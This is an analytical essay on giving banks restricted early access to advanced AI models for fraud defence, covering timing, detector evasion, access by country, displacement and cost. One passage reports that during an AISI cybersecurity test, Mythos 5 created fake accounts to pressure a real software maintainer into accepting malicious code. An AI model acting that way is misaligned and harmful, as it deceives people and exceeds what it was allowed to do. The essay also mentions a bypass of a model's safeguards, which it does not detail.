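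Criminals may not have to wait for an open-weight model either. Safeguards rarely block friendly conversation, so criminals whose scams rely on it catch up when the developer or a competitor releases a public version. Anthropic released one about nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came even sooner. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber skill from both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

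Defenders would gain more from a head start on something criminals cannot yet do. BCG expects models that can run a scam from start to finish, over days or weeks, to reach criminals within about two years. It estimates that the cost of running scams could then fall by at least 90 per cent and the number of successful scams could double or more. BCG assumes that AI's ability to carry out long tasks keeps improving tenfold a year. It also advises banks on how to prepare, so it stands to gain if they are worried. If the forecast is roughly right, the months before criminals get such a model would be very valuable to banks that were ready to use them.

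### Calculating the useful lead

Vetting and preparation use up part of the lag, and the useful lead is what remains:

**useful lead = rivals' lag − (vetting + building + deployment)**

Suppose that criminals get a similar model after eight months and that vetting takes one month. A bank that needs six months to build and deploy a new check will have it running one month before criminals get the model. A bank that needs 12 months will be five months late. The table gives the result in months for other lags, still assuming one month of vetting. The two-month row represents a scam that criminals can run on the public version, and the four- and seven-month rows represent AISI's range.

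| Rivals' lag | 3 months to build and deploy | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | −2 | −5 | −11 |
| 4 months | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| 7 months | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| 8 months | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| 12 months | 8 | 5 | −1 |

A bank that takes six months has a useful lead only if the lag is longer than seven months, the top of AISI's range, and a bank that takes a year is late in every row of the table.

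There seem to be no public figures for how long banks take to turn a new model into a working fraud control, so it is hard to say which column describes a real bank. BCG urges banks to create faster ways of approving new tools but does not say how long approval takes now. Two deadlines from regulators give a rough idea. Singapore's major banks had three months to stop using one-time passcodes for many customers' logins, which mainly meant switching something off. British payment firms had about ten months to prepare for the reimbursement rule, which led at least one of them to overhaul its defences. These are the times regulators allowed, and firms may have started early or finished late. If vetting takes one month and the lag is seven months, a bank would have a useful lead of three months for the simple change and a deficit of four months for the complicated one.

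Early access still helps a defender that can't finish before criminals get the model. The bank that needs 12 months, for example, would be unprotected for a year if it started only when criminals got the model. With early access and a lag of eight months, it finishes in month 13 and is unprotected for five months, which is seven fewer.

But that comparison overstates the benefit of early access, because the bank would not normally have to wait so long. If the developer released a public version after two months, roughly as Anthropic did, the bank could start then without any vetting and finish in month 14. Early access would have saved it one month. This assumes that the public version is good enough to build the defence. That seems likely for tasks such as reading payment records, but less likely for generating realistic scams, where a bank might gain more from fewer refusals than from an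 earlier start.

Banks and developers can shorten the process more easily than they can lengthen the lag. A developer can vet banks before it has a model to offer them, and a bank already in a programme would not need to repeat the whole process for every release. A bank can also build its testing system in advance, as Mozilla did. If those preparations left only two months of testing and deployment, the bank would have a useful lead of two months even at the short end of AISI's range.

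The length of the lag hardly matters for defences that need neither vetting nor a new model, such as a call-back rule for large transfers.

### Detectors that criminals can test against

Criminals who get hold of a detector of fake voices or images can also use it to improve their fakes. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) describe how a detector becomes easier to evade as more people can use it. They consulted technology platforms, media organisations, academics and civil society groups, and concluded that there was no single best way to handle this problem.

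Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of cloned voices, and a criminal makes 100 cloned recordings of a customer's voice. About five will get past the detector, but he does not know which. If he can only test them by calling the bank, it will probably become suspicious after the first few failures. With his own copy of the detector, he can test all 100 at home and call the bank with one that passes. The detector then no longer catches him, even though its accuracy has not changed.

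Improving the detector does little to stop a criminal who can test recordings on it without limit. If it catches 95 per cent of his recordings, he needs an average of 20 attempts for each one that passes. If it catches 99 per cent, he needs 100, which might take a computer a few minutes longer. Limiting his tests works better. If the detector were an online service that allowed ten checks a day, each success would take him about two days at 95 per cent and ten days at 99 per cent. The operator could also look for customers who submitted one slightly altered recording after another. Criminals could open more accounts to get round the limit, so the operator would need to check who its customers were.

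How much a criminal learns also depends on the output he sees from the detector. A detailed score shows whether his last change helped, while a plain yes or no reveals less. A bank can also run the detector in the background and tell the caller nothing. In this respect, fraud is easier to deal with than false news, the main concern of Leibowicz and her colleagues, because a bank can refuse a transfer without explaining which check failed, while a journalist who calls a video fake has to convince readers.

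A bank's decisions reveal something about its defenses even if the bank doesn't explain them. If a criminal submits a fabricated selfie and the bank opens an account, he knows that the image worked. BCG imagines thousands of AI agents that vary their transfer requests to learn which ones a bank stops, then share the results. A bank could make this harder by delaying its refusals, or by accepting a suspicious application and restricting the account later, though some honest customers would have to wait as well. Each failed attempt also uses up something the criminal needs, such as a stolen identity or a mule account. If he had his own copy of the detector, he could test against it and lose almost nothing, so it is still worth keeping it from him.

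Google first offered its check for SynthID watermarks to a small group of testers, then opened it to everyone. The public can now use it to check a suspicious picture, but criminals can also use it to check whether their editing has removed the watermark.

The case for limiting access to a small group is therefore stronger for detectors than for most other defences. But the first to be excluded would be the small banks that can least afford to build their own detectors. A supplier could serve them by running one detector for hundreds of banks and returning only a result. The developer of a new voice model could give that supplier a large set of sample recordings before release, so that the detector recognised the model's output from the first day. The supplier would not need the model itself, and a thief who stole the recordings could not use them to clone anybody else's voice.

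## Who is left without access and who decides

All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named for Project Glasswing in April 2026 are headquartered in the United States. Banks in other countries asked to join, and British ones were still waiting at the end of May. Shortly afterwards, the US government began making some of the decisions about access itself. If the restricted model works, leaving a bank out is unfair to its customers. It could also weaken everyone's defence if criminals move to the banks and countries that lack the model.

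The dispute so far has been about access for cybersecurity. If a developer restricted a model for stopping fraud, the same companies and governments would probably decide who got it.

### Access by country since April 2026

Bank of America, like JPMorganChase, had taken part in Glasswing from the start, according to a source in a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail, and other American banks gained access soon afterwards. Anthropic planned to admit British and other European banks within days or weeks. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have the model to keep competition fair and prevent misuse.

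European banks still had no access to Anthropic's model in May. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* reports that the US government had intervened after weeks of talks, citing national security. Anthropic was to brief the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, on the dangers the model posed to banks, but the briefing would not let banks use the model to search their own code for flaws. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer European banks its own model, GPT-5.5.

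At the end of May, Andrew Bailey, who heads the Bank of England and the FSB, said that British banks had not yet worked out their access to Mythos. According to *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), he argued that banks are too closely connected for each country to deal with the risk alone. Anthropic's expansion on 2 June reached more than 15 countries, but its announcement did not name the new members, so it is unclear how many were European banks.

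Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone, but its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company believed officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

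The order would be awkward for any bank that relied on a restricted model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check AI users' nationalities. A large bank may have fraud analysts in several countries, and its New York office probably employs foreign nationals too. Under such an order, the bank would have to take the model away from some of these analysts or stop using it.

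The Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, subject to negotiated conditions. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations first.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It had already received OpenAI's latest models. But by then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to vetted American organisations.

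Britain's AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and that the company gave no reason. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) quotes a senior US official who explained that "they're American companies". Both companies had launched the models by then, so AISI could no longer test them before release.

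AISI's exclusion could matter for fraud because government testers may notice deception that a developer has missed. In July, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. No harm resulted, but banks would want to know early about a model that uses fake identities to pressure people.

Access has widened since then. Anthropic invites security teams and life scientists to apply for access to its current model, Mythos 5.2. Its description of the model does not restrict applications by country, but it also does not give the number of successful applicants from outside the United States.

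### Where the victims and the scam compounds are

Starting with American banks was reasonable if judged by recorded losses, which are far larger in the United States than in Britain. But recorded losses depend on how much money people have and how easily they can report a crime, as well as how often criminals deceive them.

Surveys in poorer countries show that fraud is common there too. *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance*, a paper from the financial inclusion partnership CGAP, compiles several of them. In Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, more than 60 per cent of people who used digital financial services had received a fraud attempt. About 15 per cent of users in Rwanda and 14 per cent in Kenya had lost money. In Peru, 47 per cent of users had encountered fraud in the past year and 10 per cent had lost money. A $50 loss from a Kenyan's mobile account hardly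 affects the total for global fraud losses, but it may be more than that person's weekly income. The surveys cover all kinds of fraud, so they do not show how much of it involved AI.

Many of the criminals also operate far from the organisations that get access first. CGAP cites an estimate that organised crime groups have trafficked more than 220,000 people into scam farms across Southeast Asia. Police in the region can raid a compound, local phone companies can cut off its lines, and local banks can freeze the accounts it pays its bills from. An American bank can't do any of these things. The victims may live nearby too, like the young Indonesian men a Cambodian network targeted with a fake dating agency.

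It is harder to show that these defenders lose much without a restricted model. Public models can already translate and sort the messages on seized phones. CGAP describes the resources in developing economies as "grossly insufficient" to protect consumers from fraud, and a better model would not provide investigators or reliable records. Giving a police force a model with fewer refusals is also risky if some of its officers protect the compounds.

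The gap would matter more if developers restricted a model that was much better at persuasion. Banks in rich countries could then test their defences against it before release, while banks in Kenya or Peru would first encounter it when criminals used it against them. Tests at American banks might not help banks in those countries much, since Google's experiments on manipulation gave different results in India than in Britain and the United States.

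### Whether fraud moves to those left out

Displacement is the movement of fraud from well-protected targets to less protected ones. If displacement is complete, giving a few banks a better model protects their customers but moves the fraud to everyone else's.

Suppose a gang makes 1,000 fraud attempts a day, spread evenly across the customers of ten banks, and 5 per cent succeed, leaving 50 victims a day. If two of the banks then get a model that halves the gang's success rate with their customers, the new number of victims depends on how many of the 200 daily attempts at those two banks the gang redirects to the other eight.

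| | Victims at the two protected banks | Victims at the other eight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No attempts move | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Half of them move | 2.5 | 45 | 47.5 |
| All of them move | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If all the attempts move elsewhere, the two banks can truthfully report that fraud against their customers has disappeared, even though the gang has as many victims as before. A programme that measured success only at member banks would not detect this shift.

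How easily criminals can switch to less protected banks depends on the stage of the scam. A romance scammer may not know where his victim banks until he asks for money, so he cannot avoid the protected banks from the start. But he can tell the victim to move the money elsewhere first, as the criminals who deceived Barry Heitin did. Switching is easier with mule accounts, because a gang that cannot open one at a careful bank can try another.

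Britain's reimbursement rule provides some evidence about whether criminals move to other targets, though it concerns liability, not access to models. Total losses fell on payments the rule covers. They would not have fallen if criminals had only moved from one British bank to another, so displacement between banks was probably incomplete. Losses rose on payments outside the rule, which may be displacement, but nobody has shown that the same criminals were responsible.

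Targeting victims in another country used to be harder because scammers needed to speak the language. Workers in scam compounds now use ChatGPT to translate, which makes it easier for a gang to try Peru when Britain becomes difficult. The gang still needs local mule accounts and a believable story, and the average victim may have less money. Some criminals would probably decide against switching, especially while richer countries still had many poorly protected customers.

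A developer could measure displacement by admitting banks in stages, in random order. Researchers could then check whether losses rose at the banks still waiting each time a new group joined. Banks would have to share their loss figures, and those admitted last might object.

### A model of unequal defence

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) used game theory in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* to study what happens when strong AI defences cost more than many defenders want to pay. Their model covers cyberattacks and uses illustrative numbers.

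The main example has 100 attackers, who choose whether to attack, and 100 defenders, who choose strong or basic protection. They don't calculate the best strategy. Each compares results with another member of the same group and may copy them:

**probability of copying = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference))**

The payoff difference is how much better the other person is doing, and β measures how closely people follow it. If β is zero, copying is a coin toss. If β is very large, people almost always copy whoever is doing better. Putting the main example's values into the researchers' formulas gives these payoffs:

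| | Strong defence | Basic defence |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff when attacked | 0.165 | 0.188 |
| Defender's payoff when not attacked | 0.340 | 0.350 |
| Attacker's payoff from attacking | −0.508 | 0.300 |

Attackers lose when they attack strong defences, but each defender does slightly better with basic defences, whether or not an attack comes. Defenders therefore gradually switch to basic defences, and the attacks continue. Each defender ends up with a payoff of 0.188, but would get 0.340 if all of them used strong defences and the attacks stopped.

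Bashir and colleagues then added committed defenders, such as government agencies, who always use strong protection. Others copied them, but the cost kept the population from settling reliably into a secure state. When a subsidy covered the committed defenders' full costs, about six among the 100 were enough. In 10,000 games with random values, subsidies consistently did better than commitment alone. The researchers conclude that supporting a small group of trusted defenders can improve everyone's security, which is close to the argument for privileged access.

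Strong protection costs 0.41, so paying for six of the 100 defenders raises its average payoff by 0.025, just enough to overcome the 0.022 advantage of basic protection under attack. Paying for five would add 0.021, which is slightly too little. But the other 94 defenders respond to this average even though they will never receive the subsidy. A real bank that copied a subsidised competitor would notice that it had to pay the full price. Reducing the price by 0.023 for all 100 defenders would close the same gap without relying on them to overlook the full price. It would cost 2.30 in total, compared with 2.46 for the six subsidies.

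The model also assumes that attackers meet defenders at random. In the example, attacking becomes unprofitable on average once more than about 37 per cent of defenders are strong. But an attacker who could identify weak defenders would earn 0.300 from each, regardless of how many others were strong. The model leaves out this displacement of attacks onto weak defenders, which is the main reason to worry about those without access.

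Its third important assumption is that a strong target costs far more to attack than a weak one (0.85 compared with 0.10). This is plausible for hacking, where a better-defended system takes more work to enter. In fraud, a message to a customer of a careful bank costs the same as any other message. If both costs were 0.10, the attacker would still earn 0.242 from strong targets and would have no reason to stop. The random games do not test this assumption, because strong targets cost more to attack in all of them. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), which studies a similar game, also found that raising the cost of an attack makes attacking less common in the population. Fraud defences come closest to having this effect when they use up something scarce that fraudsters need, such as mule accounts or stolen identities.

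### Small banks, cost and customers

Small banks in rich countries can also be left out. In a speech on 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos. Anthropic and OpenAI now accept applications, so a small bank is more likely to lack the money and staff to use a model than to lack permission.

Even the largest banks complain about the cost. PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reports that at an event in November 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorganChase, compared paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". His bank was one of the first to receive this protection. The Financial Times published the remark on 6 December, and *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026) summarises its report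 in Chinese. The heads of two other large banks shared his resentment. Another chief executive said that his bank had switched to cheaper models for almost everything except work on the weaknesses in its cyber defences that the leading developers had exposed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had taken steps that helped safety at a commercial cost, including delaying the release of Mythos. The comparison with arsonists is also a little unfair, because the flaws were in the software before any model found them. But the developers did make them easier to find, and they earn money from helping repair them.

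The sums behind these complaints have little to do with fraud. The largest is BCG's estimate that banks worldwide could have to spend $25 billion to rebuild their systems quickly, compared with about $12 billion for an orderly change, and most of that work is replacing encryption. Searching large amounts of code with an advanced model can also be expensive, and IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* warns that this may prevent security suppliers from offering the service at an affordable price.

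Reviewing suspicious payments is much cheaper. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. Suppose a small bank handles 20,000 payments a day and its existing detector flags 216 of them. If each alert took 2,000 tokens to describe, the model could read them all for about $3.50. Even if it correctly cleared three quarters of them, staff would still have to call 54 customers, which would take nine hours a day at ten minutes a call. The bank would also have to connect the model to its payment system and satisfy its regulator. Free credits would barely reduce this work, but a ready-made service from the company that already runs the bank's payments might.

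Customers have no say in who gets access. They can't easily find out whether their bank has access to a restricted model, and few would know what to do with the information. If their bank is slow to adopt better defences and does not have to refund authorised payments, customers bear the fraud losses.

Better detection can exclude customers in a different way. CGAP warns that aggressive anti-fraud measures may shut honest people out of financial services. A detector is more likely to flag someone with a short payment history or an irregular income as unusual, and that person may find it harder to get a blocked payment released. Too little protection can also drive people away. In the Peruvian survey, 25 per cent of users reduced their use of digital finance and 11 per cent stopped using it after exposure to problems that included fraud, data misuse and network failures.

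### Who chooses

For the first two months, the developers decided who could use their restricted models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A developer knows its model best and can admit or remove a user within days. But it also sells to the organisations it selects and will naturally hear more from large customers than from a rural bank or a police unit in another country.

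The US government took a larger role in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order setting up a process for examining new models for up to 30 days before release. The process was voluntary, and the order stated that it would not become a "licensing regime" (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners they had approved. Axios reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but objected to it becoming a "long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

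In July, CNBC's sources said that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays their account and the denial from a White House official, who said that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. However, a developer that saw Anthropic switch off two models in June might hesitate to refuse a government request.

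A government has some advantages as a gatekeeper. It may have intelligence about an applicant that a developer lacks, it has no product to sell, and voters can remove it. But so far the process has been hard to follow. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the review rules were still unpublished in September, although the large developers had seen them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies did not know how to join the government's list of trusted partners.

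The government also puts its own country first, as the official's explanation about AISI shows. This works poorly against fraud because money stolen from an American may pass through banks in several countries, so America's defence depends partly on foreign banks that could stop it. The review covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A foreign bank could therefore be waiting for permission to use a closed model while criminals download an open-weight one.

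Published criteria would at least let applicants see why they had failed. OpenAI's criteria come closest to this, but they still leave much to the company's judgement. Criteria for anti-fraud access could use figures that regulators already collect. For example, the evaluation of Britain's reimbursement rule compared payment firms by how much fraud they received relative to their size. A developer could prioritise the firms that receive the most stolen money, because improvements there might help the most victims.

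But these firms may also have the weakest controls, and vetting exists to keep out organisations that cannot be trusted with a powerful model. They could receive a finished tool instead, or a supplier could test their defences for them. Either way, they would need a way to appeal a refusal. In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic called for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" when a government blocks a model. Applicants could reasonably ask for the same standards when a developer turns them away.

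### What outsiders gain from other people's access

The main argument for restricting access is that each new member adds another way for the model or its results to leak. Microsoft's experience with sharing early warnings about software flaws suggests that even vetted companies that have signed agreements can leak. A hurried expansion may also leave an excluded bank worse off if criminals get the model before anyone has used it for defence.

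Supporters can add that a small group of capable members can protect many people without access by repairing shared software. The repairs to Firefox and wolfSSL, for example, protect anyone who installs them, including people in countries with no Glasswing member.

Whether fraud defence has similar benefits for outsiders depends on which bank acts and how. If the victim's bank uses a better model to stop a payment, it saves its own customer's money, but the scammer may target someone else instead. If the receiving bank freezes a mule account that already holds stolen money, it can help victims at any bank. Refusing to open the account helps outsiders much less, because the criminal can apply elsewhere.

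Platforms and phone companies can protect many more outsiders. A social media company that removes a fake investment advertisement protects everyone who would have seen it, wherever they live and bank. The same is true when a developer bans a scam network's accounts or police arrest its organisers, although other criminals may take their place. Banks can extend the benefit further by sharing account numbers and other fraud signals. However, most American exchanges for such signals serve a single industry, and a bank in Rwanda is unlikely to belong to any of them.

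A restricted anti-fraud model would therefore help outsiders most if platforms, phone companies and the operators of shared payment systems received it before individual banks. But platforms have little financial reason to use it. The developer could make access conditional on sharing what the model finds, including with banks and police forces outside the programme. This condition would need to be stricter than Glasswing's, because other banks do not receive one bank's improved detector through a routine update.
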